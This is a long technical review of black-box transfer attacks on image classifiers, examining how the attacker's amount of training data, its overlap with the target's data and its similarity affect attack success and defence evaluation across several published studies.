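When two curves cross, the better choice depends on how much data the attacker has. On CIFAR-10, ECOC does better than no defence against an attacker with 1% of the training data (500 photographs), but worse at every larger share tested. A designer who tested only at 1% would have reported that ECOC prevents two-thirds of successful attacks.

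The sweep does not show where the curves cross. Linear interpolation between the measured points puts the crossing at about 11% of the data, or 5,700 photographs, but interpolation on a logarithmic scale puts it at about 4%, or 2,000. An owner worried about a leak of 3,000 photographs cannot tell from these results whether ECOC would help or harm.

Whether two curves cross can also depend on the attack method. Under FGSM, ECOC and the undefended network differed by about two points or less at 25%, 50% and 75% of the training data, and ECOC was nine points better at 100%. But an attacker would use whichever method works best on each target, and by that measure the curves still cross. ECOC is 18 points better than the undefended network at 1% and 14 points worse at 25%.

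It's less clear that the error-correcting codes are to blame. The CIFAR-10 defences generally use ResNet56, but for ECOC Mahmood and colleagues kept its designers' own, simpler networks, because each one predicts only part of the code. Those networks may be easier for a small surrogate to imitate, with or without the codes. An ordinary classifier built from the same networks would be a better reference for this defence.

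### When the reference moves

A change in the undefended network's results can make a defence seem to improve, as the jump between 75% and 100% did for Odds on CIFAR-10. ComDefend is ahead of the undefended network at 1% and 25% and behind it at 50% and 75%. The same jump puts ComDefend ahead again at 100%, though the attack success rate against it hardly changed over that last interval.

BaRT-4's gain grew from 6.5 to 18.4 points over that interval, although its own accuracy fell slightly, from 45.7% to 44.3%. The whole increase came from the fall in V from 39.2% to 25.9%. Of the four BaRT variants, only BaRT-7 was more accurate at 100% than at 75%, and its improvement of 3.3 points accounts for a fifth of the increase in its gain.

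Plotting D and V as separate curves reveals such cases, which a plot of A alone hides. V needs particular care because an error in it shifts the apparent gain of every defence at that data share.

### Flat, levelling and falling curves

A flat curve suggests that the amount of data the attacker holds makes no difference. BaRT-10's curve on CIFAR-10 is nearly flat, but the defence misclassifies many unaltered images. Those mistakes set a high minimum for the curve, and the attacker's data can only have a visible effect above that minimum.

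Because C&W perturbations hardly transfer, a defence's error rate under C&W gives an estimate of the floor. If b is that error rate and s the error rate under MIM, then

(s − b) / (1 − b)

estimates how often MIM fools the defence on images that it would otherwise have got right. The calculation assumes that BaRT's random mistakes and the attack's successes fall on images independently. That is probably not quite true, because some images are hard in both respects.

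| Target | MIM, 1% | C&W, 1% | Effect of MIM, 1% | MIM, 100% | C&W, 100% | Effect of MIM, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT-1 | 10.4 | 6.6 | 4 | 60.2 | 8.3 | 57 |
| BaRT-4 | 26.7 | 21.8 | 6 | 55.7 | 19.7 | 45 |
| BaRT-7 | 41.5 | 31.2 | 15 | 57.4 | 29.6 | 39 |
| BaRT-10 | 53.2 | 44.4 | 16 | 61.8 | 41.9 | 34 |

All figures in the table are percentages. The estimated effect of MIM on BaRT-10 doubles as the attacker's share of the training data rises from 1% to 100%, so the amount of data does matter. At 100%, the estimated effect of the attack falls steadily as transformations are added, from 57% with one to 34% with ten. The four variants still have similar error rates under MIM because the extra transformations also cause more mistakes on ordinary images.

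Some curves rise and then level off. BUZz-2's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 climbs from 10.4% with 1% of the training data to 25.8% with 50%, then stays between 24% and 27%. The secret transformations may limit what any surrogate can learn, or the surrogate, with only four convolutional layers, may be too small to benefit from more than 25,000 images. Repeating the attack at 50% and 100% with a larger surrogate would help to decide between these explanations. If the success rate then rises between the two shares, the small surrogate was the limit, and leaking the second half of the training data may not be safe.

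If an attack's success rate falls as the attacker's data share grows, as it does against BaRT-6 on Fashion-MNIST, the cause is nearly always a fault in the attack or chance, because an attacker with more data could ignore some of it. For a security decision, the sensible figure at each share is therefore the highest success rate at that share or any smaller one. For BaRT-6, this is 65.7% at every share from 25% upwards.

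### Including the loss of clean accuracy

Neither A nor A/(1 − V) takes account of what a defence costs when nobody is attacking. In their buffer-zone paper, Mahmood and colleagues combine the two in one number, δ. Let p be the clean accuracy of the undefended network and γ the clean accuracy that the defence gives up. The defended classifier then gets a fraction p − γ of unaltered images right. If an attacker alters all the images and succeeds on a fraction α of those, the classifier still handles (p − γ)(1 − α) correctly. The total loss compared with an undefended network that nobody attacks is

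δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α.

A smaller δ is better. An undefended network has γ = 0, so its δ is p times the attack success rate against it. A defence is an improvement only if its δ is smaller than that.

In that paper, three versions of the buffer-zone defence have a δ of 0.22 or 0.23 on CIFAR-10. BUZz-8 loses 17 points of clean accuracy and has an attack success rate of 7%. A version with four networks loses 12 points and has a success rate of 14%. The third version, a single ordinary network that returns a null label whenever its confidence is below 99%, loses 14 points and has a success rate of 11%. Mahmood and colleagues suggest choosing between such defences by whether the loss of clean accuracy (γ) or the attack success rate (α) matters more to the owner. A simple confidence threshold can perform nearly as well as BUZz-8 on this dataset, though they found thresholds much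 less effective on Fashion-MNIST.

The α in the formula must be calculated only from images that the defence classified correctly before the attack, because γ already accounts for the others. The adaptive results in the nine-defence comparison probably meet this condition, but the pure black-box results probably need correcting before they are used in the formula. For Feature Distillation, the correction lowers δ under the pure MIM attack from 0.65 to 0.53.

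### How common must attacks be?

δ describes a world in which every input is an attack. Most classifiers mainly serve honest users, who bear the loss of clean accuracy and get nothing in return. Mahmood and colleagues do not calculate how common attacks must be before a defence pays for itself, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

Suppose that a fraction q of inputs are attacks, and write α₀ for the attack success rate against the undefended network. The undefended network's overall accuracy is p(1 − qα₀), and the defended one's is (p − γ)(1 − qα). They are equal when

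q = γ / (pα₀ − (p − γ)α).

BUZz-8 has a clean accuracy of 75.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for the undefended network, so γ is 17.1 points. Against an attacker with all the data, α₀ is 74.1% and α is 7.4%. The break-even point is 0.171 / (0.688 − 0.056), or about 27%. The table gives the estimates for every data share, along with each classifier's accuracy if all inputs were attacks.

| Data share | Undefended, all attacked | BUZz-8, all attacked | Break-even, BUZz-8 | Break-even, BUZz-2 |
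|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.6% | 75.1% | 92% | 74% |
| 25% | 55.4% | 73.5% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 71.6% | 35% | 25% |
| 75% | 36.4% | 71.3% | 33% | 23% |
| 100% | 24.0% | 70.1% | 27% | 16% |

BUZz-8 is hardest to justify against an attacker who holds 1% of the training data. It prevents nearly all of that attacker's successful attacks, but the attacker does so little damage to an undefended network that 92% of inputs would have to be attacks before the defence raised overall accuracy. At every data share, BUZz-2 raises overall accuracy at a lower proportion of attacks than BUZz-8 does, because it gives up less than half as much clean accuracy. An owner who expects the training data to stay secret has much less reason to use either defence.

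The 92% break-even point is uncertain. With 1,000 test images, the 95% interval for α₀ at the 1% share runs from about 18% to 23%, so the break-even point could be as low as 82%, or the defence might never break even. The choice of attack matters more than this sampling error. FGSM, the stronger method at this share, succeeds 24.9% of the time against the undefended network and 1.5% of the time against BUZz-8, which lowers the break-even point to 78%.

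The treatment of null labels matters most. If BUZz-8 fails to classify an image when it is unaltered, the formula also counts that image as a loss when an attacker has altered it, even though a null label is then the right answer. If BUZz-8 returned a null label for all such images under attack, its break-even point would fall to about 40% for the 1% attacker and 20% for the full-data attacker. The real values probably lie between these and the ones in the table.

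A null label may also do less harm than a wrong class when the image has not been attacked. In the pure C&W test, which is close to having no attack, BUZz-8 gave a wrong class to only 0.2% of images, so nearly all of its other failures on ordinary images must be null labels, given to about 24% of them. The undefended network gives a wrong class to 7.2%. BUZz-8 is worth having even without attackers if a null label only sends the image to a person for checking, and if that does less than about 0.3 times the harm of a wrong class.

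Successful attacks may also do more harm than ordinary mistakes. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the table's accuracies imply that BUZz-8 is worthwhile against the full-data attacker when a mistake on an attacked input does at least 37 times as much harm as one on an honest input. Against the attacker with 1% of the training data, it would have to do about 1,100 times as much harm. A missed piece of malware might well justify a ratio of 37, but few applications could justify 1,100.

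### Sampling error

All these calculations start from success rates that carry some error. For a success rate s measured on n images, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n)

on either side. With 1,000 images this is at most 3.1 percentage points, when s is 50%. Small rates have narrower intervals, but the relative uncertainty is larger. BUZz-8's 0.7% at 1% could be anything from 0.3% to 1.4%, which is a factor of four. Its 7.4% at 100% could be from 5.9% to 9.2%.

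A difference between two results has a wider margin of error, up to 4.4 points if the two tests used different images. Small changes along a curve, such as those among BUZz-2's last three values, are therefore not evidence of a real change. Using the same images for both tests usually narrows the margin, because the evaluator can count the images on which the outcomes differ. That requires image-by-image results, which evaluators rarely publish. Chance alone would also normally put three or four of each dataset's 70 untargeted MIM results (14 targets at five data shares) outside their 95% intervals.

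Randomised defences add another source of variation. Mahmood and colleagues measured BaRT-7's clean accuracy again with each attack and got values about a point apart, although the defence had not changed. An evaluator should submit each adversarial example to such a target several times and average the results. If the threat model allows the attacker to resubmit an image, a single success may be enough. With two independent attempts, the 61.8% attack success rate against BaRT-10 at full data would rise to 85%, although real attempts would not be fully independent.

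### How much depends on the surrogate

Testing more images doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from training the surrogate, which starts from random weights. To measure the effect of those starting weights, Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 102 networks of the same design on all the CIFAR-10 training data, varying only the initial weights. They used two as surrogates and the other 100 as targets.

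For each of 100 test images, they made 100 adversarial examples on each surrogate, using matching settings. They then checked whether matching examples had the same outcome on each target. The outcomes agreed 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. But many examples fooled no target, whichever surrogate they came from. Without those, agreement dropped to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

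The lower figures somewhat overstate the problem, since leaving out shared failures is bound to reduce agreement. The attack method also matters. Katzir and Elovici used HopSkipJump, which produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight difference between two networks can change the outcome. MIM with a bound of 0.05 usually pushes images further across the boundary, so it may be less sensitive to such differences.

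Their experiment also measures agreement on individual examples, while a sweep reports averages. Two surrogates could fool the target on quite different images and still have the same success rate. The results therefore show that chance in training affects which attacks succeed, but not how much it moves a point on the curve. Measuring that requires repeated training, and the nine-defence comparison uses only one surrogate per point. The six attack methods don't count as repetitions, because an unusually good surrogate would help all of them.

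Suppose that success rates vary between equally trained surrogates with a standard deviation of four points. Testing one surrogate on 1,000 images gives a standard error of about 4.3 points when the success rate is near 50%. Testing it on 10,000 images reduces the error only to 4.0 points, while training five surrogates and testing each on the same 1,000 images reduces it to 2.4 points or less.

Katzir and Elovici also found that vulnerability depends mostly on the original image. They calculated the proportion of the 100 targets that each adversarial example fooled. The standard deviation of this proportion averaged 0.19 among examples made from the same CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.45 among all examples. Testing ten adversarial versions of one image is therefore much less informative than testing ten different images. A sweep should also use the same test images at every data share,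 because otherwise a set of images that are easy to attack could be mistaken for an effect of the attacker's data.

They draw a much broader conclusion, that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems. For example, an attacker trying to pass an airport's face-recognition system would not accept even a 20% chance of being caught. They also found that rehearsing on other classifiers was a poor guide. The same adversarial digits fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees, 74% of the time on average but neural networks only 8% of the time, and success on one was only weakly correlated with success on the other (0.24). This is a good argument for attackers who get one attempt and have much to lose, but it doesn't apply to someone who sends out thousands of malicious files and needs only some to get through. For that attacker, the average success rate in a sweep is the right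 figure.

### Designing a sweep that is easier to read

When an evaluator repeats a series of nested samples, each repetition should use new initial weights as well as new samples, so that the spread of results at each data share reflects chance in both. The evaluator can then calculate the difference in results between two shares, such as 10% and 30%, within each series and average those differences. Effects common to a whole series, such as an unusually helpful starting sample, partly cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other.

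The evaluator should also retune the surrogate at each data share. Mahmood and colleagues used the same architecture, learning rate and number of epochs at every share, and did not add shifted or mirrored copies of the images during training. The surrogate has more than a million weights, so it can easily memorise a training set of 500 photographs. A competent attacker with so little data would try a smaller or more strongly regularised network, and an attacker with 50,000 photographs might choose a larger one. Fixed settings simplify the experiment, but the curve then partly reflects how well those settings suit each amount of data.

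The tuning should use only what the attacker has. Since a surrogate's accuracy is a poor guide to transfer, the attacker could train several networks on the available data and check how well examples made on one fool the others. This check may show which settings work better on average, though Katzir and Elovici's results suggest that it will not predict which individual examples will succeed.

Reporting the best attack at each data share introduces a small bias, because the highest of several uncertain results is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best attack on half of the test images and reporting its success rate on the other half.

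### What a good curve leaves open

Even a precise curve shows only how a defence performs against the attacks used to produce it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences, although the original evaluators had tried to use attacks designed for each defence. Four of the 13 (Odds, ECOC, k-WTA and ADP) are also in the nine-defence comparison.

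Mahmood and colleagues summarise how these white-box attacks worked. The attackers ran PGD for 400 steps against k-WTA and averaged their gradient estimates to smooth out the jumps that the defence creates. They changed the function that PGD optimised against Odds and ECOC. Running the attack for more steps showed that ADP was weaker than its designers had thought. None of these attacks required a surrogate or any training data.

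The CIFAR-10 sweep gives similar reason to doubt three of the four defences. ADP and k-WTA were easier to fool than the undefended network at every data share, and ECOC was easier to fool at every share from 25% up. Tramèr and colleagues had also suggested that a black-box attack with queries might work well on k-WTA, and it did.

Odds, by contrast, prevented between 32% and 50% of successful MIM attacks on CIFAR-10 at every data share. That curve suggests Odds is useful, and it may be, as long as the attacker cannot get the trained parameters. The curve does not show how Odds performs if those parameters leak.

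Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network stayed at least 60% accurate in their transfer test, but their white-box attack lowered its accuracy to 46%. Here too, the transfer test alone would not have disproved a claim that the network stays at least 60% accurate under any attack within the bound.

A high success rate proves that an attacker with that much data can defeat the defence, but a low one shows only that the attack tested usually failed. So, apart from sampling error, each point on the curve is a minimum for what an attacker with that data share could achieve. BUZz-8's 7.4% comes from an attack using a single small surrogate that ignored null labels and had no image transformations. An attacker who knows how the defence works could build a surrogate from eight networks with similar transformations and train it to predict null labels as well. The nine-defence comparison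 did not include such an attack, so its success rate at any data share is unknown.

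## Amount of data, overlap and similarity

The attackers in the nine-defence comparison all started with images from the target's own training set, though sometimes only 500. An outsider might instead collect 500 similar photographs, and a thief might add a few stolen images to a large collection of their own. As an attacker's share of the training data shrinks, the amount of data available to train the surrogate, its overlap with the target's training set and its similarity to the target's data tend to fall together.

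### Three quantities behind one percentage

Call the target's training set T and the surrogate's S, and write |T| and |S| for their sizes, counting only real examples. The overlap is o = |S ∩ T| / |S|, and the data share is d = |S ∩ T| / |T|, so

d = o · |S| / |T|.

If the target was trained on 50,000 images, an attacker who has 5,000 of those images and no others has a data share of 10%. So does an attacker who has 50,000 images, 5,000 of them from the target's set, and who will probably train a much better surrogate. An attacker with a data share of 0% can have any number of images.

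Similarity is harder to quantify. Two datasets for the same task can differ in the kind of image, class proportions and labelling rules. Researchers usually vary similarity by training the surrogate on data from another source.

Amount, overlap and similarity could each affect transfer differently. A surrogate trained on few examples learns the task badly. Two networks trained on the same examples also learn the same chance patterns in them, such as grey skies in many ship photographs. Networks trained on different kinds of data may rely on different features. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) attributes transfer to features that help with classification but are easy to disturb, and that models trained on similar distributions tend to share. In its tests, targeted attacks worked better when the target model also did well on the surrogate's test data.

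### Equal amounts without overlap

Medical imaging provides a fairly clean test of overlap. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers for three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, identifying 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and detecting cancer spread in lymph nodes. They randomly divided each collection into two halves with no patients in common and trained the target on one half. They compared surrogates trained on the target's half, on the other half, and on only 50% of that other half. The attacker made no queries to the target. The attacks, FGSM and 20-step PGD, changed each pixel by at most 1% of its range.

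The results are in AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, so a lower AUC means a more successful attack.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training data | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Target's own set | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
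| Same as target | Equal size, no overlap | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target | Half size, no overlap | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Target's own set | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Equal size, no overlap | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half size, no overlap | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

With a surrogate that had the target's architecture and was trained on the target's own data, the attack lowered the AUC for retinas by 0.42. With a surrogate trained on the same number of photographs from other patients, it lowered the AUC by 0.30. Removing the overlap while keeping the amount and distribution of data the same therefore made the drop in AUC 29% smaller for retinas and, by the same calculation, 30% smaller for chest X-rays and 57% smaller for lymph nodes.

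For retinal images, halving the surrogate's training data weakened the attack more than removing the overlap with the target's data did. For lymph-node images, halving the data made no clear difference. Half the set was still 73,728 images for lymph nodes but only 19,514 for retinas, so the lymph-node surrogate may still have had enough data. Bortsova and colleagues trained each combination of data and architecture only once, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 are weak evidence.

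According to Bortsova and colleagues, the only earlier evidence on the question came from a 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues with simple networks on MNIST. In that experiment, adversarial examples also transferred less well when the surrogate had a different training set of similar size.

Bortsova and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, a medical system trained on private data is less exposed to outsiders than one trained on public data. Their own results show that shared pretraining can outweigh this advantage. They trained small targets on a tenth of one half of the data and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of the other half. When both networks started from random weights, the attack had almost no effect, and the AUC for lymph nodes, for example, fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. When both started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, the AUC for retinas fell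 from 0.88 to 0.13, although the target and surrogate shared no medical training images.

Pretraining on the same public photographs as the defender is thus a form of overlap that the attacker's share of the training data does not measure. It helped the attacker less on the other two tasks, where it also improved the classifiers less or not at all. If a hospital keeps its scans secret but starts from a popular public model, that model may be more useful to an attacker than the scans would be.

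### Varying the overlap in steps

Richards and colleagues also tested intermediate levels of overlap. To keep the amount of data constant, they trained the surrogate and the target on half of the original data each. At 0% overlap the two models use different halves, and at 100% they use the same half. In line with their view that real attackers rarely have the exact training set, they allowed no queries and also varied how many classes the two models shared. Each model had half of the dataset's classes, or 50 on CIFAR-100.

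The surrogate and target had the same architecture, which was always a version of ResNet. The attack was untargeted PGD with 1,000 steps and a bound of 0.3. If pixel values span a range of length 1, this bound is six times the one in the CIFAR-10 sweep. Richards and colleagues define success as the accuracy the target loses on test images from the shared classes. On CIFAR-100, they tested five levels of class overlap with five levels of data overlap and averaged five runs of each combination.

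The table gives the correlation of success with each kind of overlap. Mini-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues conclude that more overlap does not always make the attack more successful, and that the pattern varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, the attack did better with no shared data than with fully shared data. On Mini-ImageNet, success peaked when the models shared half of their classes and 75% of the data. The target lost 35 percentage points of accuracy there, more than at any neighbouring combination.

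The conclusion about data overlap is stronger than the figures support. Three of the four correlations have the expected sign, and the two on the datasets with 100 classes are high, but the one on CIFAR-10 has the opposite sign. More oddly, sharing fewer classes helped the attacker on CIFAR-100, and Richards and colleagues offer no explanation. The correlations also don't measure how much success rises with overlap, only how consistently it does.

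The percentage of shared data refers only to images in the shared classes. If two models with 50 classes each have two classes in common and share every image in those two, the pair is listed in the table as having 100% shared data, even though only about 4% of each model's training set overlaps with the other's. A correlation across the whole grid therefore mixes cases of nearly complete overlap with cases of almost none.

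On the two larger datasets, results varied most between runs when the models shared few classes. This is understandable, since success then depends on test images from as few as two randomly drawn classes, which may be cats and dogs in one run and ships and frogs in another.

### Masked PGD

An attacker who does not know the target's classes can waste effort on classes that the target lacks. Suppose the surrogate distinguishes two breeds of terrier. The easiest way to make it misclassify a picture of one breed is to perturb the picture towards the other. If the target has only one of the breeds, that perturbation may not fool it.

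Richards and colleagues designed masked PGD to avoid this. At each step, the attacker blanks out a random selection of the surrogate's class scores and computes a perturbation from the rest. The attacker repeats this with 100 different selections and averages the results. Because no class is available every time, the perturbation has to move the image away from its own class in a way that works against many alternatives. With 250 steps, this takes 25,000 gradient calculations per image (the paper reports 250,000), compared with 1,000 for the ordinary attack.

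On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the number of shared classes made almost no difference, and attack success rose smoothly with the proportion of shared data. A single run on part of ImageNet showed the same general trend with more scatter.

The main benefit is that the attacker can plan. Someone with a single chance to attack can split their own data into two parts that share few classes and no images, then train a surrogate on one part and a stand-in for the target on the other. Richards and colleagues regard the success rate against the stand-in as a reliable lower bound for the real attack. A defender can run the same test, which takes about a twentieth as much work as testing every combination.

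But the bound holds only if the real target's data resembles the attacker's. In these experiments, surrogate and target always drew on the same dataset, so their similarity varied only with the choice of classes. The patient in the hospital example, who photographs faces at home to fool a pain classifier, has a different camera, lighting and people. The patient could not learn how much these differences matter by rehearsing the attack on those photographs.

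### Can adversarial training help the attacker?

Richards and colleagues repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment, adversarially training both the target and the surrogate. In most combinations, the adversarially trained target was less accurate under attack than the normally trained one, by up to 5.9 percentage points. This gap grew as the models shared fewer classes, but it hardly depended on the proportion of shared data. They attribute the gap to adversarial training overfitting the target to perturbations that its own classes and data can produce, while a surrogate with other classes produces different ones.

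Adversarial training "helps the attacker" only in the sense that the hardened targets ended up with lower accuracy under attack. By the paper's own measure, accuracy lost, the attack was less successful against them, but adversarial training had already reduced their accuracy on unaltered images by more than it saved under attack. The attacker's surrogate also changed along with the defence. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates did more damage than ordinary ones to both hardened and ordinary targets, so part of the 5.9 points may come from a better surrogate. Attacking the hardened targets with ordinary surrogates would show how large that part is.

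The overfitting explanation has some support elsewhere. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one collection of videos, then attacked them with pictures from that collection and from another. Adversarial training with FGSM examples cut the average success rate of attacks computed on the undefended version of the same detector from 85.7% to 31.5% on the training collection, but raised it from 53% to 66.1% on the other.

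Serrano and colleagues call the attacks on unfamiliar pictures "cross-dataset". The term is easy to misunderstand because the surrogates and targets were all trained on the same collection, and only the pictures under attack changed. Without a defence, PGD's success rate fell from 99.6% on one collection to 65.1% on the other even when the attacker had the same network as the target, so a mismatch in training data cannot explain the fall.

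### Data from another source

Testing similarity requires training the surrogate on data from a different source. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* built two datasets for each of three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, one from Bing's image search and one from Google's. The pictures were checked by hand, and 10,000 were kept from each source, half in each class, so that the datasets did not differ in size or in the quality of the checking. The paper then also varied the class proportions and the architecture.

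Attacks lost a noticeable part of their effect when surrogate and target differed in any of these respects, and a difference in class proportions could weaken them greatly. The class proportions are part of what similarity means, and an attacker may have no way to learn them. As for the source, switching from Google to Bing also removes nearly all the overlap, so the loss combines two effects. (The researchers removed duplicates within each dataset, but the same picture can turn up in both search engines.)

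In a later and much larger study, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The backbones, which are the main networks that extract features from the image, were three convolutional networks and three transformers. Each was pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition. Four of the training sets each contained one type of fake, such as swapped faces or edited faces, and the fifth contained all four types.

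Each detector served as a surrogate against the 59 others, which gives 3,540 pairs for each attack. The attacker altered 2,000 fake images by at most 8/255 per pixel to make them pass as real. The two attacks were AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, and CW-EOT, a form of the C&W attack that optimises the perturbation to keep working under small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both fooled the surrogates almost every time, but on average AutoAttack fooled other detectors only 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT 19.5%.

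To find out what raised these averages, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other relevant characteristics fixed. The table gives the increase in success rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Surrogate and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
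| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family only | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

Shared training data thus mattered about six times as much under CW-EOT as under AutoAttack. An evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have concluded that the attacker's data was nearly irrelevant. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same backbone have similar decision boundaries close to an image, that networks with the same data learn similar features, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. They did not test this explanation by measuring gradients or features.

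The figures for training data combine overlap with similarity, because two detectors trained on swapped faces share both their images and their type of fake. All 60 detectors also trained on the same real images, so even the pairs with "different" data had a good deal in common. The effect might have been larger with separate real images.

One comparison suggests that overlap alone isn't enough for attacks to transfer well. The mixed training set contains all the images from each single-type set. Under CW-EOT, attacks between the mixed detectors and those trained on swapped, re-enacted or fully synthetic faces succeeded 24% to 34% of the time, but attacks between the mixed detectors and those trained on edited faces succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time.

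The same pairs don't settle whether a surrogate with more data than the target works better than one with less. Under CW-EOT, mixed surrogates did 0.8 points better against single-type targets than single-type surrogates did against mixed targets, but the interval runs from −15 to 17. None of the detectors had a defence, and Mamede and colleagues trained each only once.

### Taking the best of many surrogates

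The averages above describe an attacker who picks a surrogate blindly. Mamede and colleagues also calculated an "oracle success rate". For each image, they tried the adversarial examples from every surrogate in a pool and counted a success if at least one fooled the target, so the surrogate used can differ from image to image.

The mean success rate was 96.4% with both attacks and all 59 other detectors in the surrogate pool. It fell to 64.5% when the pool excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or whose training set contained all of the target's fakes. With this smaller pool, CW-EOT alone reached 62.6% and AutoAttack alone reached 29.7%.

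These rates depend heavily on the size of the pool. Under the strict rule, each target was still tested on 60 or 80 altered versions of every image, generated from 30 or 40 surrogates. If each of 60 versions had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. An attacker can match the oracle only by submitting all the versions or by knowing in advance which one will work. Mamede and colleagues therefore describe the oracle rates as upper bounds for their pool, and an attacker with a single attempt per image should expect a much lower success rate.

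The gap between 19.5% and 64.5% is still a good reason not to infer robustness from one surrogate's failure. An evaluator who uses a pool should keep it the same size when varying the share of data. Otherwise, the effect of a larger pool could be mistaken for the effect of more data.

### Commercial services in 2022

An attacker targeting a commercial service doesn't know how much data the service was trained on, or how far that data overlaps with or resembles the attacker's own. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services that Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu offered at the time. For object recognition, they trained their surrogates on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, while Amazon said that its service had access to billions of images a day.

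Averaged over all settings, the share of altered photographs that did not receive a correct label ranged from 6.4% (Alibaba) to 23.2% (Google). These figures may include photographs that the services would have mislabelled anyway, and the perturbations left some visible noise.

Mao and colleagues list the surrogate's dataset among the main components of an attack, but they compared only three treatments of one dataset: raw photographs, photographs with random rotations and similar changes, and photographs with adversarial examples added. The treatments changed success rates by about two percentage points at most and in no consistent direction, whereas FGSM beat the weakest methods by about 12 points in object recognition. Pretraining slightly lowered the rate of wrong labels for objects but raised the rate at which the service gave the surrogate's wrong label. The study shows that a few thousand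 public photographs were sometimes enough, but not what better data would have added.

That gap is typical of research on transfer. The review by Wang and colleagues sorts more than a hundred attacks by method into six categories, none of which concerns the surrogate's training data.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies seem to disagree about how much the attacker's data matters, but they varied different things.

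| Study | Amount | Overlap | Similarity | Labels from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-defence comparison | 1% to 100% | Complete for real images | Constant | Yes |
| Bortsova and colleagues | Full or half | Complete or none | Constant | No |
| Richards and colleagues | Constant | 0% to 100% within shared classes | Only classes varied | No |
| *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* | Constant | Changed with the source | Two sources, several class proportions | No |
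| Mamede and colleagues | Not isolated | Changed with the type of fake | Changed with the type of fake | No |

Bortsova and colleagues and Richards and colleagues tested the most similar things. Both found that sharing training data with the target usually helps the attacker, and CIFAR-10 is the only clear exception. The perturbation bound may explain part of the difference. Relative to the pixel range, Richards and colleagues probably allowed perturbations 30 times as large, and large perturbations can succeed even when the surrogate only roughly approximates the target. That would weaken the effect of data overlap but not reverse it, so the negative correlation on CIFAR-10 remains unexplained.

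The nine-defence comparison does not contradict these findings, because it held overlap constant. Its curves show how much an attacker with genuine training images gains from having more of them. If the medical results generalise, an attacker with the same number of similar images, but none from the training set, would probably do worse in a pure black-box attack.

Lack of overlap may be less of a disadvantage in an adaptive attack, because the target's labels give information about its decision boundaries even on images it wasn't trained on. No study in the table compares inside and outside data for an attacker who can query, and the four studies without queries included no defence other than adversarial training. Any estimate of how much overlap matters in an adaptive attack on a defence like BUZz-8 is therefore a guess.

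### An experiment to separate the three

The missing experiment requires surrogate training sets of equal size, drawn from inside and outside the target's training data. The hospital with 40,000 chest scans could run it as follows.

The hospital divides the scans at random into halves A and B, keeping each patient's scans together, and sets aside scans from other patients for the attack. Splitting by patient matters because two scans of one person can be nearly identical, so training a surrogate on one is effectively training it on the other. The hospital then trains a target on each half, both with and without the defence.

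Each half provides two samples at each of three sizes (400, 1,200 and 4,000 scans), one random and one from a single scanner. Both samples have the same class proportions and correct labels. This gives 12 surrogate sets. Each of the five repetitions uses new samples and also new initial weights, because Katzir and Elovici found that these weights affect which examples transfer. A pure attack therefore needs 60 surrogates.

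Every surrogate attacks the targets from both halves. Write s_AB for the success rate of a surrogate trained on a sample from half A against the target trained on half B, and so on. The effect of overlap is

½ [(s_AA + s_BB) − (s_AB + s_BA)].

The effect of overlap is the average success rate of the attacks from inside minus the average for those from outside. Each surrogate and each target counts once in both averages, so the advantage from an unusually good sample from half A, or an unusually weak target trained on B, cancels out. With invented rates of 62% and 58% for the attacks from inside and 45% and 47% for those from outside, the effect would be 14 percentage points.

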